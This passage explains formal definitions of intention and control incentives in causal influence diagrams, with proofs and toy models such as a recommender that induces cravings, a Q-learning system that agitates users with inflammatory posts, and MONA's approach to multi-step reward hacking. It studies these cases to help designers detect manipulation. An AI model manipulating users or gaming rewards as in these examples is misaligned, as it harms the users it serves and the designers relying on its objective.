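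Suppose the recommender cannot observe taste and pays a fee of 0.2 for each addictive item. Its only optimal policy is "always addictive", which earns 0.8. If the fee alone responded as though the recommender had shown a comedy, there would be no fee and the recommender would earn 1. This changes expected utility, so there is a control incentive on the fee. The recommender would be better off without this influence, and it pays the fee only because addictive content still earns more than the alternatives after the fee is deducted.

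The condition must hold for *every* optimal policy, which can rule out incentives one might expect to find. Suppose we extend the recommender example again so that addictive content works by giving the user a craving. The user watches if the content matches their taste or if they have the craving. Under the manipulative policy, utility depends on the craving. If the craving alone responded as though the program had shown a comedy, the user would have no craving and would not watch the addictive content, so utility would fall from 1 to 0.

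Under the helpful policy, the content already matches the user's taste, so they watch whether or not they have a craving. Since this policy is also optimal, there is no control incentive on the craving.

If we remove the program's access to the user's taste, "always addictive" becomes the only optimal policy and the control incentive on the craving appears. A control incentive on a variable thus means that every optimal policy depends on influencing that variable. Without a control incentive, the system may still influence the variable, because training may produce the manipulative policy even when the helpful one is just as good.

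### Reading the test off a diagram

These calculations need the model's functions and probabilities, but sometimes the diagram is enough. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through that variable, to a utility. A directed path follows the arrows forwards. Ward and colleagues proved that the same test applies to intention.

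In the example of Bob's garage fire, one arrow runs from his decision to the insurance payout, and another runs from the payout to his utility. A third runs from his decision to Alice's car, but no arrow leaves the car, so it is not on any path from his decision to his utility. We can therefore conclude from the graph alone that Bob does not intend the loss of the car and has no control incentive on it, however likely the fire was to spread and however much the car was worth.

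A variable can also fail the test because the decision does not lead to it. Suppose we add the insurer's solvency to the diagram. It affects the payout, and through the payout Bob's utility, but Bob cannot affect it. He might be glad that the insurer is solvent, but he did not light the fire to make it solvent.

Carey uses a separate concept, the *impact incentive*, for effects like the loss of the car. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy changes it by more than some threshold, relative to a baseline policy. In the diagram, one can exist whenever the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision, even if they are on different branches. If lighting the fire is Bob's only optimal policy and is certain to destroy the car, there is an impact incentive on the car relative to a baseline of doing nothing. A designer worried about harm, whatever the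 reason for it, needs this broader test.

### Why a missing path rules out both

Suppose the diagram contains no directed path from the decision through $O$ to a utility. Then either no directed path runs from the decision to $O$, or none runs from $O$ to any utility, because two such paths would join at $O$ to form the missing path.

The proof for control incentives looks at each possibility:

1. Suppose no path runs from the decision to $O$. Then no path runs from the decision to any of the causes of $O$ either, because an arrow would extend it to $O$. In any given setting, $O$ therefore has the same value whatever the agent decides. If we make $O$ respond to $d$, its value stays the same, and so does utility.
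2. Suppose instead that no path runs from $O$ to a utility. The value of $O$ may now change when it responds to $d$. But this can affect only variables downstream of $O$, and none of these is a utility.
3. In both cases, $U_{O_d}$ equals $U$ in every setting, so their averages are also equal. This is true under any policy, including every optimal one, so there is no control incentive on $O$.

For intention, the proof uses the requirement that a smallest set contain nothing superfluous:

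1. Suppose the agent does intend the outcome of $O$ in some setting. Then $O$ belongs to a smallest set of variables whose guarantee makes a reference policy at least as good as the actual policy.
2. Drop $O$ from the set and keep the guarantees on the other variables. Let the agent follow the reference policy.
3. If no path runs from the decision to $O$, the change of policy does not affect $O$. The remaining guarantees do not affect it either. A guarantee on one of its causes only holds that cause at the value it would have had anyway, since the decision does not affect the cause. So $O$ still takes the value we had guaranteed.
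4. If no path runs from $O$ to a utility, $O$ may take a different value, but every utility stays the same.
5. In both cases, the reference policy earns exactly what it earned before we dropped $O$, so it is still at least as good as the actual policy. This means that $O$ was superfluous and the set was not a smallest one, which contradicts step 1.

Guaranteeing both the payout and the loss of the car would remove Bob's reason to light the fire. But guaranteeing the payout alone would be enough, so we can drop the loss of the car from the set.

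Part of this result follows from the theorem about actual causes, since an agent cannot cause an outcome that its decision has no path to. The requirement of a path from the outcome to utility excludes side effects.

Carey extends the theorem to subtractive intention, which depends on whether the actual policy would lose its advantage if certain variables behaved as they would under the reference policy. His printed proof covers only the case in which those variables make up an entire smallest set. The argument above also works for larger sets, and for subtractive intention if the roles of the two policies are reversed. If a variable is off the path, resetting it has no effect on utility, so no smallest set contains it.

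He also states both theorems for groups of variables and requires a path through at least one member of the group. This condition is correct for control incentives but not for intention, which requires every member to lie on a path. If the payout and the car both behaved as though Bob had not lit the fire, Bob's utility would change, so there is a control incentive on the pair. But Bob cannot intend the pair, because no smallest set contains the car. The two tests are therefore identical for single variables but not for groups.

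### Why a path makes both possible

Soundness alone does not make a test useful, because a test that never ruled anything out would also never wrongly rule out an incentive. The completeness half of the theorem shows that no test using only the diagram could rule out more cases without sometimes being wrong. Whenever the path exists, some choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram produces a control incentive, and the same is true of intention.

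One simple model is enough for both. Take any diagram with a directed path from the decision through $O$ to a utility. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and let every variable off the path be 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1.

To check for a control incentive, we set only $O$ to the value it would have if the agent had chosen 0. That value is 0, and the rest of the path copies it to utility. Expected utility falls from 1 to 0, so there is a control incentive on $O$.

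For intention, suppose the reference policy chooses 0, which earns 0. If we guarantee that $O$ is 1, as it is under the actual policy, the rest of the path copies this value and the reference policy also earns 1. It earns less if we leave any setting with positive probability out of the guarantee. $O$ therefore forms a smallest set by itself, and the agent intends it. The agent also has subtractive intention, because the actual policy earns only 0 if $O$ takes the value it would have under the reference policy.

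Everitt and colleagues used this construction for control incentives, and Carey noted that the same model gives both kinds of intention. Ward and colleagues used a slightly more general version in which the variables need not be 0 or 1. The highest value of each variable leads to the highest value of the next, and the lowest to the lowest.

The model is artificial, but completeness requires only one suitable model for each diagram. In the model for the garage fire, the payout comes if and only if the fire is lit, and Alice's car is never damaged.

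### What the shared test establishes

If the path is missing, no model with that diagram has a control incentive or an intention. If the path is there, we know only that at least one such model has a control incentive and at least one has an intention. A particular model may have both, one or neither.

For example, suppose the recommender's user watches whatever the program shows. The diagram is unchanged, so watching still lies on a path from the decision to utility. But watching no longer depends on what the program shows, and every policy has a utility of 1. So there is no control incentive on watching, and the program doesn't intend it.

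In an example from Carey, a combination lock has two dials, each set by a separate decision, and opens only if both are at 9. If the first dial is at 9, the second decision carries a control incentive on the second dial, because moving that dial off 9 would leave the lock closed. If the first dial is at 8, the lock stays closed wherever the second dial is set, so there is no such incentive. The path from the second decision through the second dial to utility exists in both cases.

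Carey uses this example to extend part of the theory to problems with several decisions. To examine one decision, we treat the others as chance variables. If the path is missing from the resulting diagram, there is no control incentive at that decision, whatever policies the agent follows at the other decisions. He does not prove a corresponding result for intention.

Ward and colleagues describe the shared test as a key result, showing that their notion of intention "corresponds to instrumental goals". This wording suggests more than the theorems prove. The theorems establish that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when it allows an intention to influence that variable, but not that a model has one exactly when it has the other. Similarly, if a negative blood test rules out two diseases, a patient who tests positive could still have only one of them.

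Two definitions can share a graphical test and still give different results in a particular model, as the fee in the recommender example shows. Suppose we changed the definition of a control incentive so that utility had to fall, rather than merely differ. The graphical test would stay the same, because a missing path would still mean no change in utility, and in the copying model utility does fall, from 1 to 0. In the recommender example, however, expected utility rises from 0.8 to 1 when the fee responds as though the program had shown a comedy, and no other decision would make it fall below 0.8. There is therefore a control incentive on the fee under the original definition, but not under the changed one.

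Everitt and colleagues did not regard the two concepts as equivalent either. They described a 2015 definition of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and others as more refined than the control incentive because it includes only the variables that determine how an optimal policy behaves. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge a difference. Intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while control incentives concern what influence over a variable would do for optimal policies.

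The test also does not distinguish instrumental goals from final ones. A utility variable lies at the end of a path from the decision, so it passes the test just as the variables along that path do. To say that the agent wants the payout as a means to something it wants for its own sake, we have to look at where the payout sits on the path and which variables the modeller has labelled as utility.

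Carey notes that nobody has established how often a path comes with an incentive in practice. He suggests that it might be possible to adapt a known result that variables which could be statistically dependent, given the diagram, are dependent in almost all models. Something similar may well hold for control incentives, since they are absent only when utility stays exactly the same.

An outcome can lie on a path from an agent's decision to her utility without the agent intending it. The pen that Alice's charity sends to donors lies on such a path, but she does not intend to get it. This would still be true if she valued the pen at 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the example does not depend on an exact choice of numbers.

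### Drawing the diagram correctly

The test can give the wrong result if the diagram is wrong, even when the diagram predicts all the data. Suppose the payout always follows the fire and never comes without it. Someone might draw arrows from Bob's decision to both the payout and his utility, but none from the payout to his utility. This diagram fits the same probabilities as the correct one for every policy Bob could follow, but it makes the payout look like a side effect. To see the mistake, we would need to know what happens if the insurer refuses to pay. Everitt and colleagues give a similar abstract example to explain why the arrows have to represent the real causal structure, and why some weaker conventions in the older literature on influence diagrams are not enough for control incentives.

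They point out that in AI, many of the arrows follow directly from how a designer sets up the system and its objective. This makes the test most useful when a designer knows which variables affect which, but not by how much. Carey notes that with enough experimental data, one could calculate the relevant quantities directly, without the test.

The result of the test also depends on whether the diagram represents the world or the agent's beliefs. When Louis accidentally runs over his uncle, a diagram of the world contains a path from his driving, through the pedestrian's death, to what he wants, but a diagram of his beliefs has no path from the death to what he wants. Intention depends on the diagram of beliefs, while Carey treats control incentives as facts about the real situation, so the same test can give different results for the two concepts if the agent is mistaken about what causes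 what.

A harder problem is that two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about where the agent begins and ends. Carey illustrates this with a *Q-learning* example that he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Q-learning, a system learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose a Q-learning system chooses between an ordinary post and an inflammatory one for a calm user (these details are not in Carey's version). The inflammatory post agitates the user and the ordinary one does not. An agitated user clicks with probability 0.9 and a calm user with probability 0.4. The reward is 1 for a click. After enough training, the system's estimates of expected reward are 0.9 for the inflammatory post and 0.4 for the ordinary one, so it shows the inflammatory post.

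If we treat the whole system as the agent and the click as its utility, the diagram contains a path from the post, through the user's mood, to the click. The system has a control incentive on mood, because expected utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.4 if mood alone responded as though the post had been ordinary. The system also intends the agitation, because the ordinary post would be just as good if the user were certain to be agitated anyway.

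Alternatively, we could define the agent as only the component that compares the estimates and picks the highest. Its utility is the estimate itself, which depends on the situation and the chosen post. The post still agitates the user, and the agitated user still clicks, but no arrow runs from the mood or the click to the estimate. If we kept the user calm, the estimate for the inflammatory post would still be 0.9. Because no path runs from the choice to the utility through the user's mood, the test rules out both a control incentive and an intention, and the agitation is a side effect in this model.

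Both diagrams describe the same system and the same user. As Carey points out, the influence on the user may be just as finely tuned to the system's objective when the diagram treats it as a side effect. The estimate for the inflammatory post is 0.9 only because agitated users clicked during training, and a diagram of the single choice leaves out this history. If inflammatory posts stopped agitating people and the system were retrained, the estimate would fall to 0.4 and the system would have no reason to prefer them.

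The diagram with the click as utility is therefore better for questions about manipulation. Otherwise, a developer could make any Q-learning system pass the test by defining the agent as only the component that compares the estimates. But the formal theory does not supply this judgement, which depends on what the diagram is for.

Carey hopes that more basic assumptions could settle which variables to treat as decisions. He mentions 2023 work by Zachary Kenton and others that identifies agents by how they adapt when someone changes the causal mechanisms around them (the rules by which variables respond to their causes). But he notes that the result still depends on which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms and which as ordinary parts of the world.

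## Where intention and control incentive differ in the same model

If a diagram has a path from the decision through a variable to utility, a model with that diagram may have an intention to influence the variable, a control incentive on it, both or neither. To see how the two differ, we can compare the definitions and then apply them to a few small models, invented for illustration with numbers that keep the arithmetic short.

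### What each definition compares

An agent's intentions depend on the policy it follows, even if that policy is poor, whereas a control incentive must be present under every optimal policy. If training produces a system with a suboptimal policy, the control incentives in the problem may reveal little about what that system is trying to do.

Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing intends the lights to change, because the button works in the model of her beliefs. Pressing it has no effect in the model of the world, so there is no control incentive on the lights in that model.

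Ward and colleagues define intention for particular outcomes, whereas a control incentive applies to a variable as a whole. Suppose an operation saves a patient with probability 0.2, and the patient will certainly die without it. One surgeon has a utility of 1 if the patient lives, so she operates. If she operated but survival responded as though she had not, her expected utility would fall from 0.2 to 0. Another surgeon has a utility of 1 if the patient dies, so he withholds the operation. If he withheld it but survival responded as though he had operated, his expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.8. Both surgeons therefore have a control incentive on survival, but in the settings where the operation would work, she intends the patient to live and he intends the patient to die.

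The definitions also differ in how much an effect has to matter. An intended outcome belongs to a smallest set that closes the whole gap in expected utility between two policies. A control incentive requires only that expected utility change, by any amount and in either direction. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that optimal policies might "benefit (or suffer)" from control over the variable.

### Subtractive intention

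Guaranteeing an outcome gives the reference policy something it would otherwise have lacked. Carey asks the reverse question of whether the actual policy, if it lost its influence over the outcome, would still be better than the reference policy. He believes nobody had studied this question before.

As before, write $\pi$ for the actual policy and $\hat\pi$ for the reference policy. The agent has *subtractive intention* to influence a variable if $\hat\pi$ earns strictly less than $\pi$ and the variable belongs to a smallest set $Z$ such that

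$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[U_{Z_{\hat\pi}}\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U].$$

On the left side of the inequality, the agent still follows its actual policy, but the variables in $Z$ take the values they would have had under the reference policy. The right side is the reference policy's expected utility. When the inequality holds, the actual policy no longer does better than the reference policy.

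In the original recommender example, "always addictive" earns 1 and "always comedy" earns 0.5. If the program chose "always addictive" but watching alone behaved as it does under "always comedy", drama fans would not watch and the program would earn only 0.5, the same as "always comedy". Watching is therefore a smallest set by itself, and the program has subtractive intention to influence it.

Carey considers subtractive intention closer to the control incentive than additive intention is. Subtractive intention and the control incentive both start from the agent's own policy and let some variables respond to a different policy, whereas additive intention starts from the reference policy. Carey says the only algebraic difference is that a control incentive requires some loss of performance, while subtractive intention requires performance to fall to the reference policy's level or below. This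 is slightly inaccurate, because a gain would also count as a control incentive. Subtractive intention and the control incentive also treat groups of variables differently, as an example with backups will show.

There is nevertheless a real connection. Suppose that a variable forms a smallest set by itself in the subtractive test, that the agent's policy is the only optimal one, and that its beliefs are correct. Then:

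1. If the variable behaves as it would under the reference policy, the agent's expected utility falls.
2. This expected utility is an average over everything the agent might observe, so it must fall for at least one observation.
3. For that observation, the reference policy makes some decision $d$. Letting the variable alone respond to $d$ lowers expected utility, so there is a control incentive on it.

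The same argument applies when the smallest set contains more than one variable, except that the control incentive is then on the set as a whole. Additive intention has no such connection to control incentives.

Carey also argues, in an appendix, that additive intention is equivalent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original definition. The argument works for one reference policy but not for several, because the two definitions combine reference policies differently. If the man who saves George could also have saved Tom and Jim or done nothing, he intends to keep his shoes dry under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule but not under Carey's.

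### A craving that one optimal policy does without

In one version of the recommender example, addictive content works by giving the user a craving. There is no control incentive on the craving, because matching the user's taste does just as well without it.

Now suppose the program always shows addictive content, and compare this with "always comedy", which earns 0.5 because only comedy fans watch. If drama fans were guaranteed to have the craving, they would watch too, and "always comedy" would earn 1. The program therefore has additive intention to give drama fans the craving.

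For subtractive intention, we let the craving respond as it would under "always comedy", so nobody has it. The program still shows addictive content, which matches nobody's taste, so nobody watches and the program earns 0. This is less than 0.5, so the program has subtractive intention as well.

The two kinds of intention would still cover different groups of users. Carey's definition does not single out settings, but we could refine it as Ward and colleagues refined the additive one. The program would earn 0.5 if only comedy fans lost the craving, or if only drama fans did. Either loss would remove its advantage over "always comedy", so it would subtractively intend the craving in both groups, whereas it additively intends the craving only in drama fans.

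The case still holds without the tie between "always addictive" and the matching policy. Suppose each addictive item lowers the program's reward by 0.2. Matching the taste is now the only optimal policy, and it still does not depend on the craving, so there is still no control incentive. A badly trained program might show addictive content anyway and earn 0.8. "Always comedy" would earn 1 if drama fans were guaranteed to have the craving, so the program intends to give it to them. Subtractive intention is also present, because the program would earn −0.2 without any cravings. So even if a designer correctly finds that the task does not reward cravings, the trained system may still intend them.

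### Unwanted noise and a minor benefit

A builder can work or rest. Working gives her 2 units of utility but makes noise, which she dislikes enough to subtract 1. Her utility is therefore 1 if she works and 0 if she rests, so she works. If she worked but the noise were what it would be if she rested, her utility would be 2 instead of 1. Because her utility would change, there is a control incentive on the noise.

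She does not intend the noise, though. If we guaranteed the noise, resting would earn −1, so she would still have no reason to rest. If she could work without the noise, working would be even better. She does intend the pay, in both senses.

The same mismatch arises with benefits too small to affect the choice. Suppose a student can take an evening course that costs 2 and brings a qualification worth 3 and a library card worth 1. Taking the course earns her 2, and staying at home earns 0. Without the card, the course would earn only 1, so there is a control incentive on the card. But she would still take the course without the card. She would also take it if she were guaranteed the card either way, because staying at home would then earn only 1. Guaranteeing or removing the qualification alone would change her choice, so the card belongs to no smallest set of either kind.

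Additive and subtractive intention agree in both examples for a simple reason. Each effect of the decision contributes its own amount to utility, whatever the other effects are. Write $\delta_i$ for the amount by which effect $i$ makes the actual policy better than the reference policy. Guaranteeing a set of effects $S$ raises the utility of the reference policy by the sum of these amounts, and losing the same effects lowers the utility of the actual policy by the same sum. Both definitions therefore require a smallest set for which

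$$\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U].$$

For the builder, the amounts are 2 for the pay and −1 for the noise, and the gap is 1. A negative amount cannot belong to a smallest set, because dropping it raises the total. With a single alternative, the control incentive requires only that $\delta_i$ be nonzero.

Whether an agent intends a minor benefit can depend on the cost of the action in an odd way. The table varies the cost of the course and keeps everything else the same.

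| Cost of the course | What the course earns | Smallest sets | Does the student intend to get the card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | Qualification and card together | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Qualification | No |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | Qualification; card | Yes |

When the course costs 0.5, the card alone is worth the price. When it costs 3.5, the qualification would not be worth the price without the card. At the middle price, the card is a bonus with a course she would have bought anyway. The card has a control incentive at all three prices, since losing it would always leave her worse off by 1.

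This makes the control incentive the safer concept for anyone who does not want to overlook a minor motive. But a control incentive alone is weak evidence of what tipped the decision, since the agent has one for both the card and the qualification.

### Two backups, either of which is enough

Suppose a program can save a document or leave it unsaved. Saving puts one copy on each of two servers. The program's utility is 1 if at least one copy exists, and 0 otherwise.

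If the copy on the first server were guaranteed, leaving the document unsaved would also earn 1. The same is true of the copy on the second server. Each copy is therefore a smallest set by itself, and the program has additive intention to make each one.

Suppose only the first copy responds as if the program had not saved the document. The second copy still exists, so utility is still 1. Utility is also 1 if we remove only the second copy. So there is no control incentive on either copy, even though the program saved the document only to have copies of it.

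If both copies disappear, utility falls to 0, so there is a control incentive on the pair under the thesis version of the concept, which covers groups of variables. Subtractive intention also requires losing both copies, but its definition counts every member of a smallest set as intended, so the program subtractively intends each copy. Here subtractive intention agrees with additive intention and not with the control incentive on a single variable.

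The opposite happens when both effects are needed. Suppose an action provides two keys, and a safe opens only with both. The alternative becomes as good only if we guarantee both keys, but losing either one makes the action worthless. Each key carries a control incentive, and the agent intends each key in both senses. Checking for control incentives therefore identifies means that are needed together but can miss means that can replace one another, because it removes only one variable at a time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's bottle example shows the same difficulty with causes, since the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw if Billy then throws his rock.

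A designer who checked the two servers separately would conclude that the program had no incentive to influence either. One remedy is to test groups of variables. Any larger group that contains both copies also carries a control incentive, even if its other members are irrelevant, so the designer should look for the smallest groups that carry one. The designer can also test variables further along the path. If the model has a variable for whether the document survives, that variable carries a control incentive by itself, but finding it shows only what the copies are for, without identifying them.

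### The open door

So far, additive and subtractive intention have given the same results. They differ when an outcome would be useful to the alternative policy but not to the actual one.

Suppose a cleaning robot has time for only one job. Mopping the hallway is worth 1, and the mop happens to push open the door of a storeroom. Cleaning the storeroom is worth 3 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed. Only mopping will open the door, so the robot would get 0 by going to the storeroom, and it mops the hallway instead.

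By the additive definition, the robot mops with the intention of opening the door. If the door were guaranteed to be open, going to the storeroom would earn 3, which is more than the 1 the robot earns by mopping, and the open door is a smallest set by itself. Intuitively, though, the robot does not mop in order to open the door, because it has no time to go inside after mopping, and mopping would earn just as much if the door stayed closed.

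The other two tests give the natural result. If the robot mops and the door stays closed, it still earns 1, more than the 0 it would have earned by going to the storeroom, so there is no subtractive intention. There is also no control incentive, because mopping is the only optimal policy and its utility does not change.

None of the additive definition's safeguards rules out the open door as an intended outcome. The robot's decision causes the door to open, the robot may know that it will, and the door passes the graphical test because utility in general depends on whether it is open. The definition fails because a guarantee can affect the agent's choice in two ways. It can make the agent's action unnecessary, as when Bob is guaranteed his insurance payout and has no reason to light the fire, or it can remove an obstacle to a better action. The closed door explains why the robot did not choose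 the storeroom, but this does not make an open door the purpose of mopping.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's informal account of their definition obscures this ambiguity. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. Mopping could make no difference to the door in two ways. The door could be open whatever the robot does, in which case the robot would go to the storeroom, or closed whatever the robot does, in which case the robot would mop. Their formal definition uses the first possibility, as the additive definition does, while subtractive intention uses the second.

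The informal reading of a control incentive has a similar problem. Everitt and colleagues ask whether it would matter if the agent could choose one decision to influence the variable and, separately, another to influence everything else. The robot would benefit from this choice because it could have the door open, as it would be if the robot mopped, and still go to the storeroom. This benefit is the older concept of value of control, which is positive here because a robot that could set the door itself would earn 3. The formal control incentive is narrower because it depends only on whether the door matters while the robot keeps mopping.

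One could defend the additive definition by choosing the reference set more carefully. Suppose the robot could also stand idle, which earns 0. An idle robot would still earn 0 if the door were guaranteed to be open, so relative to idleness the robot does not intend to open it. Carey's rule then gives the right answer, because it requires an intention relative to every alternative. The rule of Ward and colleagues does not, because it requires an intention relative to only one. But Carey's rule works only if the reference set includes idleness, and it is awkward for the verdict to depend on this when the robot's reason for mopping is the same either way.

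Sometimes a robot does open a door to reach what is behind it. Suppose the robot has time for both jobs and must choose their order. If it mops first, it finds the storeroom open and earns 1 + 3 = 4. If it goes to the storeroom first, the door is closed and it earns only 1, from the mopping. If the door were guaranteed to be open, both orders would earn 4. If the door stayed closed despite the mopping, mopping first would earn only 1, the same as the other order. The open door now matters under the additive definition, the subtractive definition and the control incentive, as it should.

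The difference between these two robots matters for AI safety because a system can acquire access, money or permissions as a by-product of ordinary work. Other policies could have used them well, but that does not show that the system acquired them on purpose.

### Heat that makes a process safe

Replacing additive intention with subtractive intention would introduce a matching weakness. Suppose a factory can run a process or stay idle. The process makes goods worth 3 and gives off toxic fumes that would do damage worth 5, but it also gives off heat that destroys the fumes. Running the process therefore earns 3, compared with 0 for staying idle.

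If the heat alone behaved as though the factory were idle, the fumes would still do their damage and running the process would earn 3 − 5 = −2, which is worse than staying idle. The heat is a smallest set by itself, so the factory's owner has subtractive intention to produce heat. There is also a control incentive on the heat, because expected utility falls from 3 to −2.

But an idle factory produces no fumes and has no use for heat. The heat only solves a problem that the process creates, so it cannot be the reason running the process is better than staying idle. The additive definition is correct here, because guaranteeing the heat to an idle factory leaves it with 0.

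The owner might well intend the heat relative to a different alternative, such as a colder process that makes the same goods but leaves the fumes intact. If the heat were guaranteed, the colder process would be just as good. Her reason for running the process hot rather than cold is different from her reason for running it at all.

Requiring both kinds of intention would exclude the open door and the heat and keep the craving and the two backups, but it would not solve every problem. For example, a homeowner accepts a package deal in which a contractor mends his fence and fells a tree he likes, and felling the tree lets in light. If he accepted but the tree stayed standing, he would have the tree and the mended fence but not the light, for a total of 1.5. Accepting would still be better than refusing, so he does not subtractively intend the felling. He does not additively intend it either,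 even though it is how he gets the light.

The student who studies for good grades and a job is a similar case. If she lost only the job, studying would still give her 10 − 1 = 9, so neither kind of smallest set includes the job. There is a control incentive on both the job and the felling of the tree, because each makes some difference to expected utility. This low threshold is an advantage here, although it also means that there is a control incentive on the builder's noise.

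Subtractive intention, however, does better than the additive definition with the traveller who chooses a skiing package over a beach package. She would have had suitable kit on either holiday, so resetting that variable to its value under the beach package changes nothing. Resetting the variable for her skis is enough to remove the advantage of skiing. She therefore does not subtractively intend to have suitable kit, although the additive definition implies that she intends it.

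### Which concept answers which question

The table gives the result for each model. The reference policy for the craving model is "always comedy". For each of the other models, the reference policy is the only alternative the example describes, such as going to the storeroom in the open-door model.

| Model | Outcome | Additive intention | Subtractive intention | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
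| Recommender that always shows addictive content | Craving | Yes | Yes | No |
| Builder who works | Noise | No | No | Yes |
| Course costing 2 | Library card | No | No | Yes |
| Two backups | Either copy | Yes | Yes | No for one copy, yes for the pair |
| Robot with time for one job | Open door | Yes | No | No |
| Factory process | Heat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disconnected crossing button | Lights changing | Yes | Yes | No |

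The control incentive is the better concept for a designer who wants to know what a task rewards. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that incentives can help predict behaviour without a full understanding of a system's internal workings. A designer can therefore use them to compare two training methods in advance.

*MONA* (2025) uses the graphical test to compare control incentives under two forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The paper concerns failures in which the system takes several steps to obtain reward in a way its designers did not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come later. The alternative, MONA, credits it only with an immediate reward and a reward for approval of that action. The paper concludes that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later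 state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the immediate state and its two rewards.

The theorem does not firmly establish that the agents have these incentives, although it is worded as though they definitely do. It does establish that no model with the MONA diagram contains a control incentive on later states, which is the result a designer worried about multi-step schemes would care about most.

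Explaining why a particular agent acted as it did requires the concept of intention, and a control incentive cannot replace it. Suppose a recommender hooked its users by creating cravings, although an equally good policy did not need them. The existence of that policy can rule out a control incentive, but it does not explain the behavior of this recommender, which followed a different one. To explain that behavior, an investigator has to specify an alternative policy and ask what the recommender gained over it. Additive intention is a reasonable first test, but if an outcome passes, the investigator should also check whether the actual policy would have lost its advantage without that outcome. Otherwise, the investigator may mistake an unintended outcome for a goal.

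The designers' intent is easy to confuse with the agent's. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the additive definition from Ward and colleagues, but assesses intent "at the design level", by whether causing an outcome is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. That test concerns the designers' reasons, which can differ from the agent's. A company may train a recommender that intends to give users cravings without wanting that outcome itself. A company that does want to cause cravings may fail if training produces a recommender that matches each user's taste.

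To establish the agent's own intention, an investigator needs to know which policy the agent was following, what else it could have done and what it believed its actions would cause.

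## Inferring intention from behaviour

We could work out what Bob intended because the example stated what he believed and valued. A trained neural network comes with no such description. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, and it is hard to infer a causal model or a utility function from them. Its designers know what they rewarded in training, but the network may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward.

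Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use a small experiment to illustrate the difficulty. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that goals cannot be read from a network's internals, because the work they criticise examined activations (the values a network computes as it runs) rather than raw weights.

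Watching a system in ordinary conditions may not be enough either, because its behaviour can fit several utility functions. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program learns to book flights from two of a user's past choices. Each time, she chose a non-stop night flight over a cheaper night flight with a stop and a daytime flight with a stop. Her true utility subtracts 1 for each unit of cost, 5 for each stop and 3 for flying at night. The program learns a utility that also subtracts 5 for each stop but adds 1 for each unit of cost and 2 for flying at night. Both utilities predict both choices because the penalty for stops outweighs the other terms.

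Suppose the program has to choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime one that costs 4 and a night one that costs 8. Under the user's utility, the daytime flight is worth −4 and the night flight −11. Under the program's utility, they are worth 4 and 10, so it books the flight she likes less. The two utilities lead to different choices only when the circumstances change.

### A test that needs no access to beliefs

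Ward and colleagues use this idea in a second definition of intention. They represent the agent by a *policy oracle*, a rule that gives the policy the agent would follow in each altered version of its environment. We observe the agent's policy and guarantee some of that policy's outcomes. If the agent then changes its policy, and no smaller set of guarantees would have made it do so, the agent has *behavioural intention* to cause each of those outcomes.

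Write $M$ for a model of the world, $\Gamma$ for the policy oracle and $\pi=\Gamma(M)$ for the agent's actual policy. As before, $Y$ is a set of variables and $W$ gives the settings in which we guarantee their outcomes. The test is whether

$$\Gamma(M)\;\neq\;\Gamma\big(M_{Y_{\pi|W}}\big),$$

where the model on the right is the world with those guarantees in place.

To test whether Bob would burn his garage for the insurance money, we could have his insurer promise to pay him either way and see whether he still sets the fire. We do not need to know about his debts or include a utility variable in the model. We also do not have to choose a reference set, because the agent reveals an alternative by switching to it.

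However, the agent must be able to respond to the guarantee. If the insurer resolves to pay Bob but doesn't tell him, he will still light the fire, and we would wrongly conclude that he wasn't lighting it for the money. With a trained system, we can either retrain it in the altered environment, which shows what the training process produces in each environment, or show that environment to the finished system, which tests the system we already have. Ward and colleagues use the second method in their demonstrations.

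### When the two definitions agree

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural intention is equivalent to their original definition under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention on the environment. The second is that the agent follows its actual policy instead of the reference policy only if the actual policy has strictly higher expected utility. The proof also uses the same model for the world and the agent's beliefs, so those beliefs must be correct.

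The argument is simplest for an agent with just two policies, $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$:

1. If the agent keeps following $\pi$, the guarantees make no difference, because they only fix variables at the values $\pi$ gives them anyway. So $\pi$ still earns $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$.
2. If the agent switches to $\hat\pi$, it earns $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}]$. This is the right side of the inequality in the original definition.
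3. If $\hat\pi$ now earns more than $\pi$, the agent switches, by the first assumption. If they earn the same, it switches by the second. If $\hat\pi$ earns less, it stays with $\pi$.
4. The agent therefore changes its policy exactly when the original inequality holds. The same collections of guarantees pass both tests, so the smallest ones are also the same.

The second assumption settles ties in favour of the reference policy. The proof requires the agent to treat this policy as its default and return to it as soon as a guarantee makes it as good as the actual policy. Ward and colleagues summarise the assumption by saying that the agent "only adapts its behaviour to gain utility", which could be misread as saying that it keeps its actual policy when it has nothing to gain by leaving.

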